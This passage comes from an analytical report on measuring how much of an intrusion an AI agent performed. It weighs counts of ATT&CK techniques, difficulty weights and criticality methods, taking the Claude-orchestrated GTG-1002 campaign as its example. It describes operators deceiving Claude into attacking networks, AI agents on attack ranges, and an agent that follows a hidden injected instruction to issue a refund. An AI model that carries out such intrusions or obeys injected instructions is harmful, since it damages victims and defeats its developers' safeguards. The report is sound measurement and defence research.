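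Some rows overlap. In four of them, Claude gathers "system configurations", under the headings of databases, local files, system information and network settings. One set of queries could have produced all four. Merging them into one row lowers the range for the full list from 81–88 percent to 78–87 percent.

The entry may also be missing some techniques. MITRE's summary of the campaign includes lateral movement (going from one machine to another), but the entry lists no technique for it. Guru and colleagues name three techniques for GTG-1002 that aren't among MITRE's rows, including logging in to other machines over SSH, a standard remote-access tool. Counting all three as Claude's makes the AI's share 83 to 90 percent.

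MITRE's entry labels the notes Claude kept on its own attack as Generate Content, which is a doubtful fit. The definition, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, concerns material for purposes such as false personas, fraud and deceiving people. Without that row the range is 80 to 88 percent, so the mistake, if it is one, barely changes the result.

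Wrong labels for Claude's work usually have little effect on the AI's share here because Claude has so many rows. Mistakes about the operators matter more, since each extra human row would lower that share by about three percentage points.

The August count very probably still applies. An April copy of the entry has the same 26 rows. For existing campaigns against company networks, MITRE's October release notes list only patches, which are changes too small to need a new version number, such as corrected typos.

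### How new versions change old counts

MITRE revises ATT&CK about twice a year, and a revision can change a count even though the intrusion is the same. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The old tactic had grown to more than 40 techniques and mixed two aims, according to Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*. An intruder can disguise a malicious program and leave the victim's security software running, or can switch that software off.

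The split affects any step fraction that averages across tactics. Suppose an agent used four techniques to hide, an operator used one to disable the antivirus software, and the agent did everything under four other tactics.

| | Version 18 | Version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Four other tactics | 100% each | 100% each |
| Defense Evasion | 4/5 = 80% | – |
| Stealth | – | 4/4 = 100% |
| Defense Impairment | – | 0/1 = 0% |
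| Average across tactics | 96% | 83% |

The operator's one action now determines the result for a whole tactic. A pooled count of techniques would be less sensitive, but it can also change between versions. Version 19 has separate techniques for disabling security tools and disabling a firewall, which were both sub-techniques of Impair Defenses. An agent that did both would be counted as using one technique under the old version and two under the new one.

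Old and new counts can also fail to match because technique numbers change. In Anthropic's study, about 55 percent of accounts used Impair Defenses, which was then numbered T1562. The security site Hermes Codex advises analysts to move detection rules for T1562 to a new number, T1685. Someone who charted T1562 over several years without making that change would see one of the most common techniques disappear in spring 2026. The statement that GTG-1002 used 13 tactics also needs a version number, because ATT&CK had 14 tactics when Anthropic made the count and now has 15.

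ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has five more techniques for company networks and cloud systems than version 19 had in April. MITRE describes some of the additions as AI-focused or AI-enabled. Rees marks Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new. Prompt injection gives an AI instructions that make it act against its owner's or developer's wishes. The indirect kind hides the instructions in something the AI will read, such as a web page. Another addition, Anti-Automation Evasion, is a stealth technique.

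None of these additions covers an agent that runs an attack from stage to stage. A technique for this would fit most naturally under execution or resource development, but version 20 has none under either tactic. Anthropic was discussing the gap with MITRE in June, so a later version may fill it. For now, an analyst who wants to count orchestration has to add it by hand and explain the addition.

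Adding AI-related techniques to the list won't necessarily raise the AI's share. If an analyst classed the GTG-1002 operators' deception of Claude as Direct Prompt Injection, the operators would have a fourth row, and the AI's share of the full list would fall to between 78 percent (21/27) and 85 percent (23/27). One of the operators' three existing rows, obtaining access to an AI model, is also a human step that exists only because the attackers used AI.

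Version 19 of ATT&CK introduced a harder case, Query Public AI Services, which covers asking a chatbot to research a target. Under the changelog's definition, the attacker queries the chatbot, but the AI may find and analyse all of the information. The technique's name doesn't show who proposed the research or who carried it out, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing credit.

Version 20 also added a campaign entry for the break-ins at Mexican government agencies. MITRE calls that breach "AI-assisted" but uses "AI-orchestrated" in the title of the GTG-1002 entry, which is consistent with the Mexican attacker giving more frequent instructions. The published percentages for the two cases are in different units, but sorting the rows of both entries by the same rule would give two shares in the same unit.

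### How often analysts agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two people with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agree on 90 percent of their labels and would agree on 70 percent by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values from about 0.6 to 0.8 count as substantial agreement.

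Studies of ATT&CK labelling tend to report agreement in that range. Ryan and colleagues reached an average of 0.68 across 114 techniques, but only after two annotators rechecked 981 sentences, about half of those they had labelled. Even then, 43 percent of the techniques fell below the 0.7 target. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a higher agreement of 0.76 for one of its datasets, measured before the annotators resolved their disagreements. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers reached 0.67 on the easier task of judging whether an already assigned technique was correct.

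These figures overstate how consistently analysts would count steps. An analyst has to notice each step before labelling it, and some agreement scores leave out steps that only one person noticed. In *CTI-HAL*, Della Penna, Natella and colleagues (2025) had two annotators mark up the same reports. Their agreement averaged 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. In a report on a suspected Russian phishing campaign, one annotator marked 22 passages and the other 19. They had 11 passages in common, by one method of matching, and gave eight of those the same technique.

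The alpha for that report was 0.67. But the two annotators marked 30 different passages between them (22 + 19 − 11) and agreed on both the passage and the technique for only eight, or 27 percent. Two analysts could have "substantial agreement" by this measure and still list quite different steps.

Comparing whole lists gives a better idea of the problem. *AnnoCTR* (2024) compared the sets of techniques that two annotators found in the same reports, and the average F1 score was 54 percent. F1, which is unrelated to the step fraction F, combines the proportions of each list that appear in the other. The study covered only nine reports. The second annotator had trained on a similar task in a different field, so experienced ATT&CK analysts might do better.

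If a second analyst also listed 26 techniques for GTG-1002 and the list matched MITRE's equally poorly, at 54 percent, the two lists would share 14 techniques (2 × 14/52). The AI's share could still be the same if the 12 differences were all in Claude's work. But if the second analyst left out the operators' three rows as preparation and listed three more techniques for Claude instead, the AI's share would rise from 81–88 percent to 92–100 percent. Researchers who test agreement for a step fraction should therefore report it separately for human and AI steps, because a good overall score can hide poor agreement about the few human steps.

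### Language models as labellers

For logs as long as Hugging Face's, the labeller will often be an AI model. Ryan and colleagues tested seven models that anyone can download, and the best reached an F1 score of only 0.22 against the human labels. Giving a model relevant passages from the ATT&CK documentation raised the best score to 0.32. The model with that score found 41 percent of the techniques people had found, and 27 percent of its labels were correct.

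Della Penna and colleagues got much better results from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Its F1 score was 61 percent on long reports, 77 percent on shorter ones and 79 percent on the brief reports that a logistics company bought from commercial suppliers. Differences in the task probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Ryan and colleagues scored each sentence separately against 211 techniques, and about 38 percent of the sentences described none.

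All of these models are far behind current ones, so the scores are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them. Some models relied too heavily on single words. One labeled a sentence containing "evade" and "execution" as Hijack Execution Flow, though the annotators had found no technique in it. Another labeled a report that an attacker had "staged" ransomware on several machines as Data Staged, which means gathering data before stealing it. Newer models should make fewer mistakes like these, but they can't remove the ambiguity that makes human analysts disagree.

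A labeller's bias can affect the step fraction more than its accuracy does. In tests by Ryan and colleagues, one version of Google's Gemma 3 assigned more than twice as many techniques as the human annotators, while a small OpenAI model missed at least 96 percent of the techniques. Suppose an agent used 20 techniques in an intrusion and its human operator used five, so the AI share was 80 percent. If a labeller added ten false techniques from the agent's long transcript and none from the operator's short messages, the measured share would be 30/35, or 86 percent. If it found only half of the agent's techniques but all of the operator's, the measured share would be 10/15, or 67 percent.

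An analyst can estimate this bias by having people label a sample of the same log without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include every human action, because operators produce so few that a random sample would contain very few of them. Each label also needs to come with the log entries that support it, so that reviewers can see whether two techniques rest on the same command and can relabel the entries when MITRE releases a new version of ATT&CK.

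## Weighting steps by difficulty

A count of techniques gives a routine network scan the same value as an exploit that took weeks to write. Weighting each step in proportion to its difficulty corrects for this. The usual measure of difficulty is the time a skilled person would need to complete the step.

Suppose an AI performs nine steps that would each take a skilled person 6 minutes, and a human performs one step that would take 10 hours. The AI performs 90 percent of the steps. Weighted by time, the AI's steps count for 54 minutes and the human's step for 600, so the AI's share is 54/654, or about 8 percent.

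If 90 percent seems too high and 8 percent too low, a possible compromise is to weight a step of t minutes by ln(1 + t), where ln is the natural logarithm. This weight grows as steps get longer, but more and more slowly. The nine 6-minute steps have a weight of 1.95 each and the 10-hour step has a weight of 6.40, so the AI's share is 17.5/23.9, or 73 percent.

| Weight of a step | AI does the nine short steps | AI does the long step |
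|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | 10% |
| Minutes | 8% | 92% |
| ln(1 + minutes) | 73% | 27% |

In the last column, the roles are reversed. An unweighted share of 10 percent would make the AI's contribution look minor, although it did the only step that takes a skilled person more than a few minutes.

A step's minutes are the time a skilled person would need for it, regardless of who performed it. Anthropic's two example tables for GTG-1002 instead give the time the AI and the humans each spent. If the AI finished the 10-hour step in 10 minutes and the human spent 54 minutes in total on the other nine steps, the AI's share would be 16 percent (10/64) by time spent but still 92 percent by difficulty.

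### Minutes or logarithms

With minutes as weights, splitting steps no longer changes the result, because nine steps of 6 minutes weigh the same as one step of 54. The share also stays the same if the skilled person is twice as slow at everything. But one long step can outweigh all the others, so the result may depend on a single estimate. If the human's step would take 4 hours instead of 10, the AI's share rises from 8 to 18 percent, and if it would take 25 hours, the share falls to 3 percent.

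Logarithmic weights make the AI's share much less sensitive to that estimate. Over the same range, from 4 to 25 hours, the share only falls from 76 to 71 percent. But it again depends on how steps are split or merged. Merging the AI's nine steps into one 54-minute step lowers its share from 73 to 39 percent, and dividing the human's 10 hours into a hundred 6-minute steps instead lowers it to 8 percent.

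The AI's share also depends on the unit of time. For the same ten steps, it is 26 percent with ln(1 + hours) and 83 percent with ln(1 + seconds), so the 73 percent partly reflects the choice of minutes. Plain minutes are the better weight for a published figure, as long as the analyst also publishes the time for each step so that readers can see whether one step dominates.

### Five sources of weights

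| Source | How an analyst gets it | Main uncertainty | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert estimates of human time | Ask specialists how long the step would take | The guess may be far off in either direction | Problems that appear only when someone tries the step |
| Measured human times | Time skilled people on a copy of the task | Few people try each task, and their speeds differ | People who fail or give up |
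| First-solve times | Look up how long the first team took in a hacking contest | The time depends on who entered | The typical expert, and work unlike contest puzzles |
| Required skill level | Judge how much experience the step takes | The levels are coarse and have no agreed numbers | How long the step takes |
| Failure rates | Have many models or people try the step | The rate depends on who tries and for how long | The effort behind each success |

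All five come from contests and capability tests, and using them to divide credit between a human and an AI adapts them to a new purpose. The nearest thing to a difficulty measure for real attacks is a Google DeepMind framework. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) propose judging each stage of an attack by how much time, effort and knowledge it takes human attackers, and by how hard the attack is to scale up. They wanted to find the stages that AI could make much less demanding, so that defenders could concentrate on those. An analyst could use the same measures as weights in a step fraction, but that would be a new use for them.

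### Human times, measured and estimated

METR has published some of the most thoroughly studied data on how long people take to complete tasks, though the tasks are in software rather than intrusions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of these tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. People typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people took 4, 10 and 25 hours, the geometric mean is 10 hours (the cube root of 4 × 10 × 25), while the ordinary average is 13. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no usable measurement.

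Leaving out failed attempts can make a task look easier than it is. If three of four professionals gave up on the 10-hour step in the example, its weight would be based only on the time taken by the one who succeeded.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has collected similar times for hacking tasks and uses them to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it can complete with a given chance of success. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for 80 percent success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models from that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend.

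These times are least reliable as weights for the longest tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and few people have been timed on any of the six. A 10-hour step falls in this poorly measured range, and it accounts for almost the whole result when steps are weighted by time.

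The safety research firm Lyptus Research ran a study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the time horizon for 50 percent success has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A horizon measures what a model can do alone, so it can't be converted into a share of an intrusion. The human completion times used to calculate it are more useful, because an analyst could find tasks that resemble an intrusion's steps and use their times as weights.

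First-solve times are easier to collect because contest organisers already record them. In capture-the-flag contests, players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench, a test built from four such contests, uses puzzles with first-solve times from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours. But the first team to solve a puzzle is usually much faster than a typical professional. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) relied mainly on Cybench's times to estimate others. Peters later agreed that relying on first-solve times might help explain why the resulting AI time horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

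Peters acknowledged in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) that the estimates relied heavily on AI assistance and that all the longer tasks came from contests. As a follow-up, Peters planned to pay a security expert for estimates and check them against first-solve times where possible.

Some published times are too long. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of AI models on hacking puzzles, gives an average human time of 41.6 hours for a puzzle that 82 percent of people solved, and 2,439.9 hours for another, which is more than a year of full-time work at 40 hours a week. These figures almost certainly include time when people were asleep or doing something else, so an analyst shouldn't use them as working time.

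### Attack ranges and real intrusions

AISI also builds ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a chain of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it, or an average of 37.5 minutes per step, but some steps may take five minutes and others several hours.

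In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole chain in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. A later version completed it in six of ten. These are completion rates rather than step fractions, because no human took over when the model got stuck.

If a human had finished the attack after the model completed the first 22 steps, the AI's unweighted share would be 22/32, or 69 percent. Weighted by expert time, its share would be 90 percent if the last ten steps take an expert 2 of the 20 hours, and 40 percent if they take 12. The 20-hour total for the whole range isn't enough to determine which weighted figure is right.

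Estimates for real intrusions have the same problem. Unit 42's estimate of two weeks for human teams covers a whole ransomware attack, so it doesn't show which steps were hard. Elapsed time doesn't measure difficulty either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites Mandiant's finding that attackers in 2025 were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, but an intruder may work for only a few hours in that time. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) finds no comparable human-speed baseline for the intrusion into Hugging Face.

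Splitting a step into smaller ones doesn't change its total time weight, so experts can estimate how long a human would need for each whole sub-goal. Estimating a time for each of the 17,600 actions in that case would be impractical. The shortcut works only if either the AI or a human did all the work on a given sub-goal. Several experts should make the estimates separately, without knowing who performed which part.

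### Skill levels and failure rates

AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks into four levels of required skill. Tasks at the lowest level require a technical background but little knowledge of security. The next three levels are apprentice (roughly 1–3 years of experience), practitioner (3–10 years) and expert (10 years or more). In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, only 8 of 70 tasks are at the expert level.

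The levels rank steps but don't show how much more an expert step should count. Suppose the nine short steps in the example need an apprentice and the long one needs an expert. Numbering the levels from 1 to 4 gives weights of 2 and 4, and an AI share of 18/22, or 82 percent. Using the minimum years of experience gives weights of 1 and 10, and a share of 9/19, or 47 percent.

Failure rates can put difficulty on a finer scale. Researchers often use item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model completes a task is

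P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated b from many models' successes and failures and compared it with human completion times for METR's tasks. The logarithm of human time rose nearly linearly with b. The fitted line explained 81 percent of the variation, and each extra unit of b corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

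The scale for b has no natural zero, so this isn't an argument for logarithmic weights. On the line that Liu and colleagues fitted, the 10-hour step is about 5.6 units harder than a 6-minute step. If the short steps have a difficulty of 1, the long one has 6.6 and the AI's share is 58 percent. If they have a difficulty of 5, the long one has 10.6 and the share is 81 percent. Both scales fit the data equally well, so item response theory can rank steps but can't determine the AI's share of the difficulty.

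Plain failure rates have a zero, but strong models reach it too easily. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so weighting steps by its failure rate would give no weight to tasks that take experts eight hours or more. At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues left out Cybench tasks that no model solved, because difficulty estimates for them would be unreliable.

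The rates also depend on how many tokens the models may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A model that fails under the lower limit may only have run out of tokens.

An analyst should calculate a step's failure rate only from the runs that reached it. If four of ten runs reach a step and three of those complete it, the failure rate is 25 percent, even though seven of the ten runs never got past it. Even this rate may not measure the difficulty of the step itself. AISI notes that when a model stalls, analysts can't tell from the record whether the step was too hard or the model couldn't sustain a long plan.

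Benchmarks also cover the steps of an intrusion unevenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index of model ability, but most of them test how well AI can build exploits. Their failure rates would be poor difficulty weights for steps such as sorting stolen files.

### Tedious steps and steps that only people find hard

Weighting steps by time gives tedious steps too much weight. If the human spent the 10 hours reading stolen documents one by one, the step needed patience more than skill. The best solution is to weight each step by the time a skilled person would need using ordinary tools sensibly. If that person could write a script to sort the documents in 20 minutes, the step's weight falls from 600 minutes to 20, and the AI's share rises from 8 to 73 percent (54/74).

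An analyst can account for dull work that nobody can script by multiplying each step's time by the hourly cost of the labour. If the nine short steps need a specialist who earns five times as much as someone who can read the documents, the AI's share is 270/870, or 31 percent. But when the question is how much labour the AI saved, it is appropriate to count ten hours of dull work as ten hours.

A more serious objection is that different tasks are difficult for AI and for people. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a task that AISI estimated would take an expert about 12 hours. In *AIRTBench*, models solved the puzzle with the 41.6-hour average in 0.4 to 1.4 minutes. But Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems struggled with some seemingly simple tasks, such as recovering from basic errors during long tasks.

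AISI has evidence that human time is still a useful guide. For 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, although individual tasks varied widely. Weighting steps by human time raised to these powers gives the AI a share of between 8 and 26 percent in the example, so weighting by the AI's own effort leads to much the same conclusion as weighting by human time.

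Human completion time is more weakly related to difficulty for AI when tasks are short. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Weighting by time would count a 30-minute step ten times as much as a 3-minute one, even though the two would be about equally hard for an AI. This matters if the step fraction is meant to measure the AI's ability, but much less if it is meant to measure human labour, since an AI that easily completes a 12-hour job still saves someone 12 hours of work.

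### A fixed reference operator

How long a step takes also depends on the target and the tools. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its 20 hours may be far too low for a well-guarded company. If a working exploit is already public, someone can download and run it in minutes instead of spending days writing one. In the example, that could reduce the human's 10-hour step to 6 minutes and bring the AI's share by time back to 90 percent.

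AI also changes how difficult a step is. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe an earlier RAND study in which people with access to AI tools almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. They found that by April 2026, AI had made the abilities these challenges require much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Weights based on what a person with the latest AI can do would therefore be outdated within months.

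The remedy is to define a single reference operator for all steps. This could be a professional with five years' experience who has the scanners, scripts and public exploits that existed on the day of the intrusion, but no AI model. The operator faces the same target and defences as the attacker did, and knows what the attacker knew when the step began.

The reference operator's toolkit has to exclude AI, because an operator who could use the attacker's own agent would need almost no time for anything the agent can do, and the AI's work would get almost no weight. An analyst comparing intrusions across years could fix the toolkit at a single date, so that better scanners alone don't change the AI's share.

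### One technique, many difficulties

ATT&CK techniques are too broad for each to have a standard weight. Develop Capabilities, for example, includes writing exploits, which can mean changing a few lines of a published program or turning a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a previously unknown flaw can take experts months.

Suppose the human's step in the example is exploit development, which could take anywhere from 6 minutes to two months of full-time work (about 320 hours). The AI's share by time could then range from 90 percent to 0.3 percent. An analyst should therefore base the weight on the particular step and use the technique only as a label. If the record contains only the technique's name, the analyst should give the weight as the full range.

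Even good estimates need a range. Let L and U be the lowest and highest plausible times, added up separately for the AI's steps and the human's. The AI's share by time is then between two bounds:

L(AI) / (L(AI) + U(human)) ≤ F ≤ U(AI) / (U(AI) + L(human))

If every time in the example could be half or double the estimate, the AI's steps count for 27 to 108 minutes and the human's step for 300 to 1,200, so the AI's share is between 2 and 26 percent. The extremes are unlikely, since they require all the estimates for the AI's steps to be wrong in one direction and the estimate for the human's step in the other. Even the upper bound is far below half, so the analyst can safely conclude that the human did most of the work as measured by time.

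## Weighting steps by how much the outcome depends on them

Weighting by time gives almost no weight to a five-minute step, even if the whole intrusion would have failed without it. Criticality weights avoid this, but they are harder to measure than time, because the analyst has to work out what would have happened if the attackers had skipped the step or done it differently.

### Four meanings of criticality

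A step can be critical in at least four ways: the attack would fail without it (necessity), the attackers have few other ways to get the same result (scarcity), nobody can undo it (irreversibility), or it determines how much damage the attack does (harm). The table lists four steps from an invented ransomware attack on a hospital.

| Step | Who | Necessary | Few alternatives | Irreversible | Determines harm |
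|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with one of 40 stolen passwords | Agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gain administrator rights through the only known flaw | Operator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Erase the only copy of the server's logs | Agent | No | No | Yes | No |
| Choose to lock patient records instead of payroll files | Operator | No | No | No | Yes |

The attackers had to log in, but any of the other 39 passwords would have worked. They could also have demanded a ransom for the payroll files, but locking the patient records endangers patients.

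The AI's share of these steps is 50 percent whether the analyst counts every step or only the necessary ones. It is 100 percent if the analyst counts only irreversible steps, and zero if the analyst counts only steps with few alternatives or only those that determine the harm.

Whether the final download in the GTG-1002 campaign is attributed to Claude or to the operators matters little in an unweighted count. But data theft can't be undone, so if the download was the only irreversible step, attributing it to the operators instead of Claude would change the AI's share of irreversible steps from 100 percent to zero.

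### Removing a step

The most direct way to measure necessity is to remove a step and see how much less often the attack succeeds. The weight of step i is

c(i) = P(success with every step) − P(success without step i)

In principle, an analyst could build a copy of the target network and run the attack many times with every step allowed, then many times with step i blocked. If the attack succeeds in 80 percent of full runs and 30 percent of blocked ones, the step's weight is the difference, 0.5. For a past intrusion, experts would usually have to estimate both success rates.

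The result depends on what the attackers are allowed to do after losing the step. If they must continue exactly as they did in the original attack, the test measures necessity, and the hospital login gets the largest possible weight. If they can look for another way, the test measures scarcity, and the login gets a weight near zero because they can try the next password.

Agents are good at working around a missing step, which complicates the test. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of how language models reason, notes that a sentence may be necessary for an answer even though the model would reliably write it later anyway. To measure a sentence's importance, the study compares 100 reruns with the sentence and 100 without it. From the second set, it uses only the reruns in which the model wrote something different in the sentence's place.

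With an approval gate, the analyst must also decide whether to remove the gate along with the approval. Removing only the approval leaves the agent waiting for the operator's answer, which stops the attack, so the approval gets the largest possible weight. Removing the gate too lets the agent carry on, so the approval gets a weight of zero.

A deeper problem is that weighting makes no difference when every step is necessary. Suppose an agent performs nine steps, an operator performs one, and the attack always succeeds with all ten and always fails if any one is missing. Every step then has a weight of 1, and the AI's share is 90 percent, the same as in a plain count. An analyst can also still change the result by splitting steps. If the operator's step consists of nine necessary parts, counting them separately lowers the AI's share to 50 percent.

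Removing steps one at a time has the opposite problem when one step can replace another. If an agent and an operator each find a separate way into a network, removing either step alone doesn't change the outcome. Both steps therefore get a weight of zero, although the attack needed at least one of them.

### Choke points

An analyst can look for scarce steps by drawing a graph of attack routes. Each point is a position the attackers could hold, such as control of a particular server, and each arrow is a step from one position to another. The analyst lists the routes from the internet to the attackers' goal and finds the choke points, which are positions that many routes pass through.

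Suppose there are three ways to reach a server, one way to take control of it, and two ways to get from there to a database, which makes six possible routes. Every route includes taking control of the server, so that step has a weight of 1. Each way of reaching the server is on a third of the routes, so it has a weight of 1/3, and each way of getting from the server to the database is on half of them, so it has a weight of 1/2. If an AI agent reaches the server, a human operator takes control of it, and the agent continues to the database, the AI performs two of the three steps, but its weighted share is 45 percent (0.83/1.83).

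These weights are only as accurate as the graph. Taking control of the server becomes less critical if the agent discovers a new route around it. Choke points also don't always lead to much harm. In data analysed by the security research firm Cyentia, about one in four choke points exposed 10 percent or more of an organisation's critical assets.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense scores choke points in its *Top ATT&CK Techniques* project, which helps defenders choose which techniques to guard against first. According to a 2022 description published with Picus Security, the researchers searched public threat reports for techniques that had many other techniques directly before and after them. The more neighbours a technique has, the higher its choke-point score.

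The project combines this score with two others. Prevalence measures how often attackers use a technique, and actionability measures how many published ways exist to detect or prevent it. Actionability should not affect the weights in a step fraction, because a new detection rule would then change the weight of a step an attacker took last year.

Even the choke-point score is a doubtful weight for steps in a single intrusion. Microsoft, which took part in the project, gives Process Injection as an example of a possible choke point. Such a technique may have many neighbours because attackers find it useful in many situations, but they might not have needed it in a particular intrusion. Exploiting the hospital's only known flaw, on the other hand, could be indispensable even if the technique used has few neighbours.

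The score doesn't measure harm either. Microsoft listed a "Damage Impact" measure and graphs of possible attack paths as future work. In *Prioritization of the Detection Engineering Backlog*, Prager and Leidy (2022) recommend the project's calculator to defenders but caution that MITRE never designed ATT&CK for numerical scoring.

### Cost bottlenecks

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework combines difficulty with criticality. Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage where significant hurdles make it hard for the attacker to continue and give the defender a better chance to intervene. They then designed tests to see whether AI could reduce the resources an attacker needs at those stages.

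The final result is a "cost differential score" for the model. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that evaluators could weight the test results by how common or critical each attack chain or bottleneck is, but they do not specify the weights.

One analysis lists three bottlenecks for phishing: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it to the victim. Suppose an AI performs six of the seven stages of a phishing attack and a human performs the delivery. The AI's share is 86 percent of all stages but 67 percent of the bottlenecks. A stage that was a bottleneck for people may no longer be one once attackers have a capable model, so the analyst also has to decide whether to count the bottlenecks for people working without AI or for attackers who have it.

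### Replaying the transcript

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method for finding which step caused an agent to fail. An investigator who has the agent's full transcript can restore everything the agent could see at a chosen step, have the same model decide again, and let it continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often a new decision at that step changes the outcome.

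In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent decides to refund the customer, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the visible harmful act, but it follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier. An intrusion has the same structure when an operator picks a database and an agent copies it.

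Restarting from an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) tested this rule on a simulated four-step chain in which one step retrieves information and a later one usually acts on it. Shah's rule selected the acting step in all 60 runs, while an alternative that keeps the randomness in later steps fixed selected the retrieval step in 52. If a human did the retrieval and an AI acted on it, the two rules would usually credit different parties.

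A decisive step can still have a measured effect of zero. If an agent makes the same choice every time, having it decide again changes nothing, so the test can't detect that step's influence. Mahale also found that the alternative rule gave the decisive retrieval step an effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's chance of success after each step of a run. The paper studies coding agents that failed to fix software bugs, but the same measure could divide credit for a successful intrusion among its steps. Suppose the chance of success starts at 20 percent. An agent's scan raises it to 30 percent, its exploit raises it to 80 percent, and the operator's choice of database raises it to 100 percent. The agent contributed 60 of the 80 percentage points gained, so its share is 75 percent.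 Splitting the exploit into ten steps wouldn't change this share, because together they would still add 50 points.

The calculation breaks down for a very reliable agent. If the agent starts with a 98 percent chance of success, only two percentage points remain to be divided between the AI and the operator. If the agent then makes a mistake that lowers the chance to 30 percent, and the operator's correction raises it to 100 percent, the AI's contribution is −68 points, or −3,400 percent of the two-point gain.

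Replay also takes a lot of resources. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 reruns for each failed run they analysed, and could reproduce only 74 percent of the runs they tried, even though the agents worked in isolated software environments that are easy to copy. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of individual steps were too weak to locate with feasible resources. To replay a real intrusion, an investigator would need a copy of the victim's network and someone to play the human operator, whose original decisions can't be rerun.

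Judging steps by reading the transcript takes much less work but is often wrong. Shen and colleagues had four AI models mark the first mistake in each failed run. At 66 percent of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. A human software engineer did little better. The researchers tested ten of the steps the engineer marked and found no drop at five. Spotting a mistake is a different task from judging how much a step contributed to success, but these results are a reason to distrust criticality weights that an analyst assigns by reading alone.

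### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves the double-counting problem of removal tests. It is a participant's average contribution over all the orders in which the participants could have joined. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair division rule in cooperative games, meaning the only one that satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions.

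Suppose the AI alone would succeed with probability 0.3, the human alone with probability 0.1, and both together with certainty.

| Order of joining | AI adds | Human adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then human | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Human first, then AI | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The AI gets 60 percent of the credit and the human 40 percent. If neither could succeed alone, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 1. Averaging over both orders gives each half the credit, regardless of how many steps the AI performed.

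With more than two participants, the general formula, which *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to divide credit among AI agents, is

φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φ(i) is participant i's credit, n is the number of participants, and v is a group's chance of success. The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and s is the size of that group. For one human and one AI, this reduces to

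AI's share = [v(both) + v(AI) − v(human)] / [2 × v(both)]

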